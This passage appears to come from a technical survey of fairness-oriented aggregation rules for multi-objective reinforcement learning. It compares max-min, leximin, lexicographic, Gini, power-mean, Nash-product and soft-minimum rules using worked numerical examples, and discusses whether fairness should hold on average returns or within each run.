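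The 2024 method scores −1,681 here and −1,455 in its original paper, partly because the scores were calculated differently. Park and colleagues averaged each road's return over training runs and then took the minimum. If one run neglects the north road and another neglects the south, averaging first hides both failures. Byeon and colleagues took the minimum for each trained policy before averaging.

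Other work extends the approach to new settings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, optimise fairness objectives from recorded data alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) protects against a flawed reward function by optimising for the worst case over many possible ones, though its max-min algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a policy that small changes would barely improve. Researchers have also used max-min training to handle conflicting human preferences when training language models.

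### Leximin and fixed priorities

*Leximin* settles the ties that the max-min rule leaves open. It compares the lowest returns first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. In Four-Room, it prefers (1, 3) to (1, 1). A leximin solution is always Pareto-optimal, because raising one return without lowering any other improves the sorted list. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) notes that some authors call leximin "max-min fairness", which can be confused with the max-min rule.

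A series of linear programmes can find the policy that maximises the worst component, then the next worst, and so on. The first programme finds the highest possible minimum. The designer then fixes every component that cannot rise above that level, maximises the minimum of the others, and repeats until every component is fixed.

Other methods rank the components by importance instead of by their returns. One of these, *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, also gives each component a threshold t_k, above which further gains don't count. In the Q-learning version defined in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent replaces each Q_k(s, a) with min(t_k, Q_k(s, a)). In every state, it keeps the actions that are best on the most important component, then uses the next component to choose among those.

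Suppose component 2 has the highest priority in the running example, with a threshold of 2. Only B and C reach it, and C is chosen because it scores higher than B on component 1. If the threshold is 3.5, only B reaches it, so B is chosen and component 1 gets no reward. Thresholds therefore protect the highest-priority components, but they protect the others only if they are set low.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses slack instead of thresholds. It keeps every policy whose return on the first component is within a chosen distance of the best, then moves on to the next component. If component 2 comes first with a slack of 2, the agent ends at (5.33, 2), as it would with a floor of 2. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies a similar tolerance to the choice of action in each state.

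The learning algorithms are less reliable than the definitions. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier algorithms were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states after it, doesn't apply to them. Some agents trained with them never reached their goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a method that adjusts the policy directly.

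### What the rule ignores

Under the max-min rule, gains above the minimum don't count, however large they are. If A earned 10,000 on component 1 instead of 10, the rule would still pick (3, 3). Taking A 1% of the time would raise component 1 to about 103 and lower component 2 only to 2.97. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar priority for the worst-off members of society, but reward components are not people and may have no claim to that priority.

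A high minimum does not guarantee a small gap between components. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) tested classifiers, including one trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO greatly improved accuracy for the worst group compared with ordinary training, but it scored worst on a measure of fairness between groups among the variants of the method tested. A designer who wants a small gap has to limit it separately.

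A component that can barely improve may determine which policy is best. Add a third component to the running example that earns 0 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.1 under C. Component 3 is now the lowest under C, and under this rule raising it justifies almost any loss in the others. The best policy takes B about 98% of the time and A otherwise, for returns of (0.20, 3.92, 0.20). Compared with C, component 1 loses 2.8 and component 3 gains 0.1. If component 3 were stuck at −1 whatever the agent did, the minimum would always be −1 and the rule would rank all policies equally. Adding an exact copy of an existing component changes nothing, whereas in a plain sum it doubles that component's weight.

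Measurement noise causes a similar problem. Suppose ten components have the same true return, and each is measured with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest measurement will be about 1.5 below the true return on average, so an agent that trains on whichever component looks worst is partly responding to measurement error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the equivalent problem for classifiers, where a model either overfits the noise or ends with unequal losses if one group's labels are very noisy.

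### Replies to these problems

Multiplying a component by a larger number makes it less likely to be the minimum, but the designer then has to justify the number. Byeon and colleagues accept that their method works best when all components have the same units.

A designer can set a floor for a component instead of including it in the minimum. If component 3 only has to reach 0.1, and the rule maximises the lower of the other two, the agent chooses C again. To set the floor, the designer must know roughly what is achievable. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates what is achievable during training. Its adversary may choose only conditions that some policy appears able to handle, so hopeless cases don't dominate training.

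Softening the minimum spreads training over more components. ERAM's ν and the smooth approximations to the minimum in some aggregation rules both do this. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) penalises the adversary for weighting tasks very unequally and gives every task a minimum chance of selection. An earlier paper on classifiers, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), shifts weight between groups gradually instead of switching entirely to the worst one at each step, and describes this as important for stability.

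*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) warns that a few outlier groups can make the worst-case objective trivial, and discusses averaging the k worst groups instead. In the three-component example, setting k = 2 changes the choice back to C, whose two lowest returns average 1.55. A larger k protects the worst component less, and k = 3 gives a plain average, which selects A.

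## Which aggregation rules favour equality, and how large a gap does each allow?

The plain sum does not depend on how returns are distributed across components, and the max-min rule depends only on the lowest return. Many aggregation rules lie between these two, counting every component but giving more weight to those with lower returns. With these rules, the designer chooses a degree of aversion to inequality instead of a gap limit ε. Economists developed most of them to compare income distributions, and judge the rules by a few axioms.

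### Three axioms

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, and Siddique and colleagues use the same three requirements:

- More is better. A list of returns that Pareto-dominates another gets a higher score.
- Components are interchangeable. Swapping the returns of two components leaves the score unchanged.
- The *transfer principle* (also called the Pigou-Dalton principle) holds. Moving an amount δ from a better-off component to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as δ is smaller than the difference between them.

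A transfer may reverse which of the two components is larger. Moving 8 units turns (10, 0) into (2, 8). If the components are interchangeable, this is as good as (8, 2), which results from moving 2 units. Treating components as interchangeable only makes sense once they share a scale.

The plain sum meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because a transfer doesn't change the total. It scores (10, 0) and (5, 5) equally, and in Fan and colleagues' example it ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). A weighted sum with unequal weights also fails the second requirement. The max-min rule fails the first, since (1, 3) and (1, 1) tie, and its score doesn't change when a transfer turns (0, 2, 8) into (0, 5, 5). Leximin meets all three. Minimising the gap between two components meets the second and third but not the first, so it can rank (1, 1) above (5, 2).

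The axioms don't determine whether A or C is better in the running example. Going from A to C lowers component 1 by seven units and raises component 2 by only three, so it is not a pure transfer.

### Lorenz dominance

Sorting each list of returns from lowest to highest and computing its running totals shows which comparisons the axioms settle.

| Returns | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
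|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6, 8) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| (3, 5, 5, 7) | 3 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| (1, 6, 6, 7) | 1 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

One list *Lorenz-dominates* another if its running totals are never lower and at least one is higher. Here (3, 5, 5, 7) dominates (2, 4, 6, 8), and two transfers of one unit turn (2, 4, 6, 8) into (3, 5, 5, 7). Every rule that meets the three axioms therefore ranks (3, 5, 5, 7) higher. Neither (2, 4, 6, 8) nor (1, 6, 6, 7) dominates the other, so rules can rank them differently. The max-min rule ranks (2, 4, 6, 8) higher, but (1, 6, 6, 7) has the lower Gini index (0.225 against 0.25).

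Anthony Atkinson linked such comparisons to welfare in 1970, independently of similar ideas that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published in 1969 (Aaberge, 2017). Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) credit Shorrocks (1983) with extending the method to lists with different totals. With that extension, one list dominates another exactly when every rule that meets the three axioms ranks the first higher.

In the example, the running totals are 0 and 10 for A, 0 and 4 for B, and 3 and 6 for C. Both A and C dominate B. C also dominates every mixture of B and C, because its minimum and its total are both higher. But along the edge from C to A, the minimum falls while the total rises, so no point dominates another. Every rule that meets the axioms therefore chooses a point on that edge, and the rules differ only in how close that point is to A.

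### The generalised Gini rule

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced a rule that attaches weights to ranks instead of to components. Write J₍₁₎ for the lowest return, J₍₂₎ for the next, and so on up to J₍ₙ₎, where n is the number of components. The *generalised Gini rule* maximises

w₁·J₍₁₎ + w₂·J₍₂₎ + … + wₙ·J₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0 and weights that add up to 1.

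The lowest component gets the weight w₁. The score is the smallest weighted sum that any assignment of these weights to the components can produce. Siddique and colleagues explain that the rule meets all three axioms and that it approaches the plain average when the weights are nearly equal, the max-min rule when w₁ is close to 1, and leximin when each weight is vastly larger than the next.

With two components, let T be the total and G the gap. The lower return is (T − G)/2 and the higher one is (T + G)/2, so the score is

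w₁(T − G)/2 + w₂(T + G)/2 = ½[T − (w₁ − w₂)G].

The rule therefore applies a fixed penalty of w₁ − w₂ per unit of gap, as the multiplier does when it enforces a gap limit. Since w₂ is positive, the penalty per unit stays below 1, so the rule never picks a dominated outcome. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the score equals the mean return multiplied by one minus the Gini index.

In the running example, A scores 10(1 − w₁) and C scores 3 for any weights, so the agent chooses A while w₁ is below 0.7 and C once it is above. As with a weighted sum, the choice jumps from corner to corner, so if a designer raises w₁ gradually, the gap stays at 10 and then drops to 0.

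This jump fits a general result in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), which shows that the best policies under the Gini rule, or any other concave piecewise-linear rule, also maximise some weighted sum, though they may only tie for the maximum. For example, if C′ at (2.5, 2.5) replaces C, the Gini rule switches from A to the mixture at (2.86, 2.86) when w₁ passes about 0.71.

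With more than two components, applying a penalty λ to the largest difference between returns is still a kind of Gini rule. Apart from a common factor, the lowest return gets weight 1 + λ, the highest gets 1 − λ, and all the others get 1. Because the middle weights are equal, transfers among the middle components don't change the score.

Another weakness of the Gini rule with three components is that the return on one can determine whether a trade between the other two raises the score. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from the lowest return to the highest, and the agent can move components 1 and 2 from (4, 6) to (3, 8.5). If component 3 is at 20, the move raises the score from 6.2 to 6.35. If component 3 is at 0, the move lowers the score from 1.8 to 1.75. Component 3's return doesn't change in either case. This can't happen with rules that add up a separate function of each return.

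### Atkinson's rule and the Nash product

Atkinson scored a distribution by its *equally distributed equivalent*. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes this as the income that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone received it. For returns, with an aversion to inequality of α, it is

[(J₁^(1−α) + … + Jₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α)) if α is not 1, and (J₁·J₂·…·Jₙ)^(1/n) if α = 1.

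These expressions are power means with exponent p = 1 − α. With α = 0 the score is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the smallest return. Fan and colleagues note that the transfer principle holds whenever p is below 1, that is, for every positive α. The returns (6.5, 1.5) have an average of 4. Their score is 3.12 with α = 1 and 2.44 with α = 2, so they rank above C's (3, 3), which scores 3, with α = 1 but not with α = 2. Atkinson's measure of inequality is the percentage by which the score falls below the average, here 22% with α = 1 and 39% with α = 2.

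Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) explain the usual interpretation of α, the degree of inequality aversion, in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*. If α is 3, it is worth taking 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to someone half as rich, because 2³ = 8. This holds only for very small transfers, since a large one changes the ratio between the two incomes. They cite surveys that found an average aversion of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in the Canadian province of Ontario, while applied studies often use 0.5 or 1. These figures concern people's incomes, so a designer has no particular reason to use them for a robot's speed and energy consumption.

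The case α = 1 is the *Nash product*, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It is easy to see why it rewards transfers. If a is larger than b, moving δ from a to b changes their product by

(a − δ)(b + δ) − ab = δ(a − b − δ),

which is positive as long as δ is smaller than the difference.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, derive the Nash product without assuming the transfer principle. Their first three axioms are that higher returns are better, that components are interchangeable and that the score is continuous. The fourth is that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between their returns on each component. If every state offers at least four actions, the Nash product is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies identically.

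The Gini rule fails the ratio axiom. With weights of 0.9 on the smaller component and 0.1 on the larger, doubling component 1 and halving component 2 raises the score of (1, 4) from 1.3 to 2 but lowers the score of (4, 1) from 1.3 to 1.25. The case for the Nash product therefore depends on whether only ratios should matter. Using only ratios suits components with a meaningful zero and no common unit. When components share a scale, it discards information, because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200.

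Mandal and Gan also bound the welfare that an agent loses while it learns in an unknown environment. The bound for the Nash product grows exponentially with the number of components, n, while the bounds for the max-min and Gini rules don't depend on n. Most of this difference arises because the rules score welfare on different scales. If each return can reach H, the Nash product can reach Hⁿ. When each bound is divided by the largest possible score under its rule, the Nash bound is only n times the other two.

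### Sums of exponentials as a soft minimum

A third family replaces powers with exponentials. With steepness k, the score is

−(1/k)·ln[(e^(−kJ₁) + … + e^(−kJₙ))/n].

*Inequality and welfare* traces this family of rules to Pollak (1971) and Kolm (1976). Adding the same amount to every component raises the score by that amount, so these rules respond to differences between returns, whereas the power rules respond to ratios.

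The score lies between the average and the minimum. *RVPO* (2026), which applies the formula to rewards for language models, shows that when kJ varies little between components, the score is close to the average minus k/2 times the variance. As k grows, the score approaches the minimum, and it never exceeds the minimum by more than ln(n)/k. This bound follows from taking logarithms, because the sum of exponentials lies between its largest term, e^(−k·min), and n times that term. *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization with Application to Minimal Bounding Sphere* (2019) proves the corresponding bound for the maximum.

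With ten components and k = 1, the score can be up to 2.3 above the minimum, and keeping the error below 0.1 requires a k of about 23. Some papers leave out the division by n, which puts the score between 0 and ln(n)/k below the minimum but doesn't change any ranking. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) finds that this formula approximates a maximum almost as well as any equally smooth convex function can.

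During training, a smooth rule works like a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) gives the slope of the soft minimum as a weighted average, with component i's weight proportional to e^(−kJᵢ). ERAM, the max-min method from Byeon and colleagues, weights components similarly.

Some smooth versions of the minimum violate the axioms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) suggests averaging the returns themselves with weights of this kind. With a steepness of 1, that score is 0.27 for (0, 1) and 0.07 for (0, 4). Raising component 2 from 1 to 4 lowers the score because the weight on the higher return shrinks faster than the return grows. An agent maximising this score would sometimes have a reason to do worse on the leading component.

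### The gap that each rule permits

A smooth rule's formula and the exchange rate determine how large a gap the rule allows. The derivation here uses elementary calculus and does not come from a published source.

Suppose that component 1 leads and that it gains r units for each unit component 2 loses. Maximising a power or exponential score is equivalent to maximising u(J₁) + u(J₂) for some increasing function u whose slope u′ falls as returns rise. If component 2 gives up a tiny amount δ, the sum changes by

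r·δ·u′(J₁) − δ·u′(J₂).

At the best point inside an edge or a smooth stretch of the frontier, this change must be zero. Otherwise a small step one way or the other would raise the score. Therefore

u′(J₂)/u′(J₁) = r.

For power rules the slope is u′(J) = J^(−α), so (J₁/J₂)^α = r and

J₁/J₂ = r^(1/α).

For exponentials the slope is proportional to e^(−kJ), so e^(k(J₁ − J₂)) = r and

J₁ − J₂ = ln(r)/k.

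Fleurbaey and Zambrano's example fits the first formula. With an exchange rate of 8 to 1 and an inequality aversion of 3, the ratio is 8^(1/3) = 2.

On the edge from C to A, r is 7/3 and J₁ = 10 − (7/3)J₂. Solving this equation together with each formula gives the agent's choice.

| Rule | Returns | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, α = 0.5 | (7, 1.29) | 5.71 | 8.29 |
| Nash product (α = 1) | (5, 2.14) | 2.86 | 7.14 |
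| Power, α = 2 | (3.96, 2.59) | 1.37 | 6.55 |
| Exponentials, k = 1 | (3.59, 2.75) | 0.85 | 6.34 |

Unlike a weighted sum or the Gini rule, a smooth rule can select any point inside the edge between A and C, which the agent reaches by randomising between the two. A small change in α or k moves the choice only slightly. For example, k ≈ 0.17 gives (6.5, 1.5). With two components, the exponential rule accepts an extra unit of gap only if total reward rises by at least tanh(kG/2), which increases from 0 at equality towards 1 as the gap G widens. The gap settles where this required rise reaches 0.4. Under the Gini rule, the required rise is the same at every gap.

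The drawback is that no smooth rule here selects exactly C. When returns are equal, a smooth rule gives both components the same weight, so any exchange rate above 1 makes some gap worthwhile. The Gini rule gives component 2 the larger weight as soon as it falls behind, so it can stay at C for exchange rates up to w₁/w₂, which is 7/3 when w₁ is 0.7.

The choice of rule matters where the frontier is lopsided. On the rounded frontier, a quarter-disc of radius 10, the exchange rate is 1 where the two components are equal, so every rule in this section, including the plain sum, either chooses (7.07, 7.07) or ranks no other point above it.

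### When the exchange rate is very high

In the earlier case where A earns 10,000 on component 1 instead of 10, the exchange rate rises from 7/3 to about 3,332, and the rules give very different results.

| Rule | A earns 10 | A earns 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, w₁ = 0.75 | (3, 3) | (10,000, 0) |
| Power, α = 0.5 | (7, 1.29) | (9,997, 0.001) |
| Nash product | (5, 2.14) | (5,000, 1.5) |
| Power, α = 2 | (3.96, 2.59) | (170, 2.95) |
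| Exponentials, k = 1 | (3.59, 2.75) | (11.1, 3.00) |
| Max-min rule | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Gap limit, ε = 5 | (6.5, 1.5) | (8.00, 3.00) |

The Gini rule goes from no gap to the largest possible gap, and would keep choosing C only if w₁ were above 0.9997. Among the rules that trade components off, the exponential rule limits the gap best, because its gap grows only with the logarithm of r. Each of these rules bounds the gap only to the extent that something else bounds the exchange rate.

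If a designer knows that r never exceeds R, setting k = ln(R)/ε keeps the gap within ε wherever the formula applies. With R = 10 and ε = 5, k is about 0.46. In the original example, where r is 7/3, the same k allows a gap of 1.84, so choosing an R well above the actual r makes the rule much stricter than the limit of 5 requires.

Sometimes one component can rise without any loss to the other, which makes the exchange rate infinite. In the Four-Room maze, for example, the agent could turn (1, 1) into (1, 3). Any rule that satisfies the first axiom, that more is better, must rank (1, 3) above (1, 1). It must also rank (1, 1000) above (1, 1), so it cannot guarantee a cap on the gap.

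### How far can the lagging component fall?

The lagging component may have lost little even when the gap is wide. With α = 2 and the larger A, the gap is about 167, but component 2 is only 0.05 below its max-min return.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano start from equality and ask how far one person could fall in exchange for unlimited gains to another, with welfare held constant. If α is 1 or less, the person can lose everything. If α is greater than 1, the person keeps at least a fraction 2^(1/(1−α)) of their starting level, which is half for α = 2 and 71% for α = 3. With an exponential function, the largest loss is ln(2)/k. Starting from C, component 2 would stay at or above 1.5 with α = 2 and 2.31 with k = 1.

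Adding components weakens the protection for each one. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that when two other components gain without limit, a component is guaranteed to keep only a fraction 3^(1/(1−α)) of its level. By the same calculation, one of ten components is guaranteed only a tenth of its level when α = 2.

Mandal and Gan prove that the Nash product gives each of n components at least 1/n of its max-min return, provided the agent can randomise between policies. The guarantee does not cover deterministic policies, so it is consistent with the result for α = 1. If the only options are (3, 3) and (10,000, 0.001), an agent that must choose one picks the second, because its product is 10 and the first has a product of 9. An agent that can mix the two gets a much higher product by choosing each half the time. Its average return is then about (5,000, 1.5), so component 2 keeps half of its max-min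 return of 3.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano object that the exponential rule gives no protection to people who start below ln(2)/k. This objection assumes that zero is the lowest possible level, which is true of incomes but often not of rewards. They also propose a rule that protects a larger share of low incomes than of high ones. It applies the power formula to the logarithm of y/c, where y is income and c is a guaranteed minimum. With c = 1 and an aversion of 2 in that formula, a person who starts at 4 keeps at least 2, and a person who starts at 100 keeps at least 10.

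### Negative returns

Many reward components are penalties with negative returns, such as the waiting times in the traffic simulations. The logarithm of a negative return is undefined, and the Nash product can rank a worse outcome higher, since (−10, −10) has a product of 100 and (−5, −5) a product of 25. The power rule with α = 2 maximises −1/J₁ − 1/J₂, which is 1.11 for (−1, −9) and 0.4 for (−5, −5), so the rule favours inequality when returns are negative.

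With α of 1 or more, any list that contains a zero scores 0, so A and B tie. Such ties can slow early training, just as using the minimum slowed it for MDQN in Four-Room.

One response is to keep returns positive. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which combines language-model rewards using power means, assumes that every reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum. Another response is to add a constant c to every return before applying the rule. Ebert's *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* (1997) analyses such shifted power rules and places them between rules based on ratios and rules based on differences.

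Adding a large constant c as a precaution removes most of the Nash product's preference for equality. Even c = 1 changes the choice in the running example from (5, 2.14) to (5.67, 1.86), which widens the gap from 2.86 to 3.81. With c = 10, the rule chooses A, because 20 × 10 is more than 13 × 13.

*RVPO* uses exponentials because they work for any real number, and the standardised rewards it combines can be positive or negative. However, the gap that a given k allows depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the same returns in units a tenth as large multiplies every number by ten, so k = 1 allows a gap of only 0.085 in the original units instead of 0.85. Dividing k by 10 restores the original gap. Returns in the thousands therefore need a small k, or the rule is almost the same as the max-min rule.

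The Gini rule avoids both problems. Ebert shows that rules linear in the sorted incomes rank outcomes the same way when all incomes are multiplied by a common factor or shifted by a common constant. A designer who cannot set a meaningful zero can still use the Gini rule, but must accept the sudden jumps between A and C.

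## Should the limit hold on average or in every run?

Every gap limit so far has applied to average returns. With ε = 1 in the running example, the agent takes A 10% of the time and C otherwise, so its average returns are (3.7, 2.7). These differ by only 1, but one run in ten ends at (10, 0), with a gap of 10. The mixture of A and B that averages (2.86, 2.86) has no gap on average, although every run ends with a gap of 10 or 4.

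The same issue arises with aggregation rules. An agent can maximise either the welfare of average returns, f(E[G]), or average welfare, E[f(G)], where G is the list of returns from a single run. The field usually calls the first scalarised expected return (SER) and the second expected scalarised return (ESR), as Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) do in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*.

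| Requirement | Best policy | Average returns | Runs that end at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages at most 1 | A 10%, C 90% | (3.7, 2.7) | 10% |
| Gap at most 1 in at least 95% of runs | A 5%, C 95% | (3.35, 2.85) | 5% |
| Gap at most 1 in every run | C | (3, 3) | none |
| Highest Nash product of averages | A 29%, C 71% | (5, 2.14) | 29% |
| Highest average Nash product | C | (3, 3) | none |

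In a one-step choice, the average welfare of a mixture is the average of its actions' scores, so randomising never helps. Smooth rules therefore switch abruptly from one single action to another, as the Gini rule does. With the power rule, the agent takes C if the inequality aversion α is above about 0.42 and A if it is below.

The square root of the product and the logarithm of the product always rank two lists of returns in the same order, so they rank policies identically by the welfare of average returns, but they can rank them differently by average welfare. Suppose the agent can get (4, 4) for certain, or equal chances of (1, 1) and (9, 9). The gamble has higher average welfare under the square root (5 against 4), while the certain outcome has higher average welfare under the logarithm (2.77 against 2.20). When the agent maximizes average welfare, the designer's choice of formula therefore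 affects how much risk the agent accepts as well as how much inequality.

### Repeated and irreversible decisions

Suppose the agent faces the same choice 100 times in each run, and its return is the average reward per decision. If it takes A with probability 0.1 each time, the gap in a run still averages 1, but its standard deviation falls from 3 to 0.3, so most runs end close to (3.7, 2.7). An agent that can count its choices could remove the remaining variation by taking A exactly every tenth time. Peng and colleagues accept that the welfare of averages makes sense for repeated decisions like this.

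Discounting limits how much repetition helps. With γ = 0.99, an endless run averages out luck only as well as about 199 equally weighted decisions would, so the standard deviation never falls below about 0.21. Repetition also requires luck to be independent from one decision to the next. A drought that lasts the whole run affects every decision in it, so the farmers' losses don't average out.

If the agent decides only once and nobody can undo the result, the average (3.7, 2.7) describes an outcome that never happens. The same is true when each decision affects different people. For example, a doctor's good results with later patients do not compensate an earlier patient harmed by the treatment.

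### Diamond's objection and fair lotteries

Economists had this dispute long before reinforcement learning researchers did. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a society that follows expected utility theory must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that amounts to giving one indivisible good to one of two people. Giving it to person 1 produces utilities of (1, 0), and tossing a fair coin for it produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With equal weights, Harsanyi's expected sum is the same for both procedures. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives person 2 a chance.

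Average welfare gives Harsanyi's answer here under any rule that treats the two people alike, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same score. The welfare of averages compares (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5), so it gives Diamond's answer if the rule favours equality.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that decisions on behalf of society must meet standards of rationality at least as strict as those for private decisions, including the independence axiom, which a preference for the toss violates. John Broome replied by describing the outcomes more fully. If person 2 loses without having had a chance, that unfairness is part of the outcome, so (1, 0) by decree differs from (1, 0) after a fair toss. A preference for the toss then violates no axiom. An agent could use this reply only if its reward depended on how it reached the decision.

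Diamond's side also has a difficulty, as shown by a third lottery in which a coin flip gives both people 1 or both people 0. The table uses the minimum as the aggregation rule.

| Lottery | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums | Mean of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The welfare of averages is the same for the last two lotteries, although one always ends in inequality and the other never does. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler argued in 1997 for rules that account for inequality both in the averages and in the final outcomes. The mean in the last column is a simple example of such a rule.

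Fan and colleagues use the same coin toss to argue for computing welfare in each run and then averaging. They compare the toss with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The Nash product of the averages is higher for the toss, even though every run leaves one user with nothing. This shows that Diamond's argument is weak when a compromise is available, though it doesn't refute him, because the good in his example could not be divided. Diamond's argument also depends on the components being people, since it relies on Person 2's complaint about never having had a chance, and that complaint has no equivalent for a reward component such as energy use.

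### Fairness at every step

A third option is to apply the rule to the rewards at each step and then add up the scores:

E[ f(r(0)) + γ·f(r(1)) + γ²·f(r(2)) + … ]

Scoring each step separately gives an ordinary single reward, so standard algorithms can maximise it without any memory of the past. It is also the strictest of the three options. Under the minimum, the Gini rule and (for non-negative rewards) the power rules, the step scores never add up to more than the score of the run's total rewards.

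Maximising the minimum at each step can give less of both rewards than maximising it over the whole run. In the version of the running example with C′ at (2.5, 2.5) instead of C, suppose the agent chooses seven times without discounting. Choosing A or B makes that step's minimum 0, so an agent that maximises the stepwise minimum takes C′ every time and ends with (17.5, 17.5). An agent that maximises the minimum over the whole run can take A twice and B five times, which gives (20, 20).

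Stepwise rules can also make an agent more cautious. With exponential penalties and a steepness of 1, a single loss of 4 gets a penalty of e⁴, or about 55, while four losses of 1 get about 11 in total. A rule applied to the whole run's total would treat the two cases the same, since both sum to −4. The stepwise agent therefore avoids large single harms even when later rewards would make up for them, which is reasonable if the harm is permanent.

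Learning may be slower, though. The stepwise minimum stays at zero until the agent finds an action that rewards every component at once. With exponential penalties, rare steps with very large penalties dominate the average, so the agent needs many more samples to estimate that average.

### Why ordinary planning fails

By Jensen's inequality, if the welfare rule is concave, the average welfare of the runs is never higher than the welfare of the average rewards. For example, an agent that takes A and C equally often has average rewards of (6.5, 1.5), with a geometric mean of 3.12, but its runs score 0 and 3, which average 1.5. The inequality is reversed for the gap, so the average gap within runs is at least as large as the gap between the average rewards. A limit on the average gap within runs therefore guarantees the same limit on the gap between average rewards, but the reverse is not true.

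Siddique and colleagues' fair version of deep Q-learning is meant to maximise the welfare of averages under the Gini rule. But the learner picks its next action by scoring the one next state it reached, instead of first averaging over all the states it might have reached. They acknowledge that it therefore optimises average welfare, a lower bound on the intended objective. Their policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, don't have this problem.

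Average welfare is harder to plan for because the value of future rewards depends on past ones. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the agent maximises the product of two components and can choose between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). Counting only future returns, (1, 1) is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so (10, 0) is better, with a product of 100 against 11. The Bellman equation gives each state one value regardless of past rewards, so it cannot represent this choice.

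*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates the standard result that a finite, discounted Markov decision process with a single reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so memory doesn't help. Maximising the welfare of average returns may require randomising, but Siddique and colleagues found that it still doesn't require memory, because a memoryless policy can reproduce the visit frequencies of any other policy.

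Fan and colleagues show how much memory can matter for average welfare, where welfare is the geometric mean of the users' rewards. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and everyone else gets 1. An agent that remembers who was rewarded first leaves out that user, so everyone ends with 1 and welfare is 1 in every run. A memoryless agent picks that user with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone ends with 0, which makes welfare 0 for that run, so its average welfare is 1/n.

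If the memoryless agent picks at random, every user's average return is 1. The welfare of averages is then perfect and the gap between averages is zero, but with ten users, in 90% of runs one user still gets nothing and another gets 2.

### A plan that stops being best midway

A plan that is best from the start may no longer look best partway through, which decision theorists call *dynamic inconsistency*. Siddique and colleagues illustrate it with two reward components and three states, visited in order. The agent chooses Up or Down in each of the first two states, and nothing changes after the third. The Gini weights are 5/9 on the lower return and 4/9 on the higher. From the first state, the best plan is to choose Up twice, but an agent that starts in the second state prefers Down.

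These illustrative rewards produce this pattern. In the first state, Up gives (0, 4) and Down gives (1, 1). In the second, Up gives (4, 0) and Down gives (2, 2). With γ = 0.9, the plans that begin with Up compare as follows.

| Choice in the second state | Returns from the start | Score | Returns from the second state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (3.6, 4) | 3.78 | (4, 0) | 1.78 |
| Down | (1.8, 5.8) | 3.58 | (2, 2) | 2 |

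Both plans that begin with Down in the first state score at most 2.8. Judged from the start, Up is the better choice in the second state because it makes up for component 1 falling behind in the first step. But if the agent counts only future rewards once it reaches the second state, component 1 no longer appears to be behind, so the agent switches to Down and ends with the lower score.

One remedy is to remember the first reward. If the agent adds (0, 4) to the discounted future returns, it gets the same scores as at the start and stays with Up. Another is to keep the weights that applied at the start. Component 1 has the lower return under the best plan, so its weight is 5/9. With that weight fixed, Up scores 2.22 in the second state and Down scores 2, so the agent still chooses Up.

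Siddique and colleagues adapted the example from *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2013), which solves the whole problem as a linear programme for a given start. Siddique and colleagues also prove that the best score doesn't depend on the starting state when the agent maximises the Gini rule over long-run average rewards per step, in worlds where the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run.

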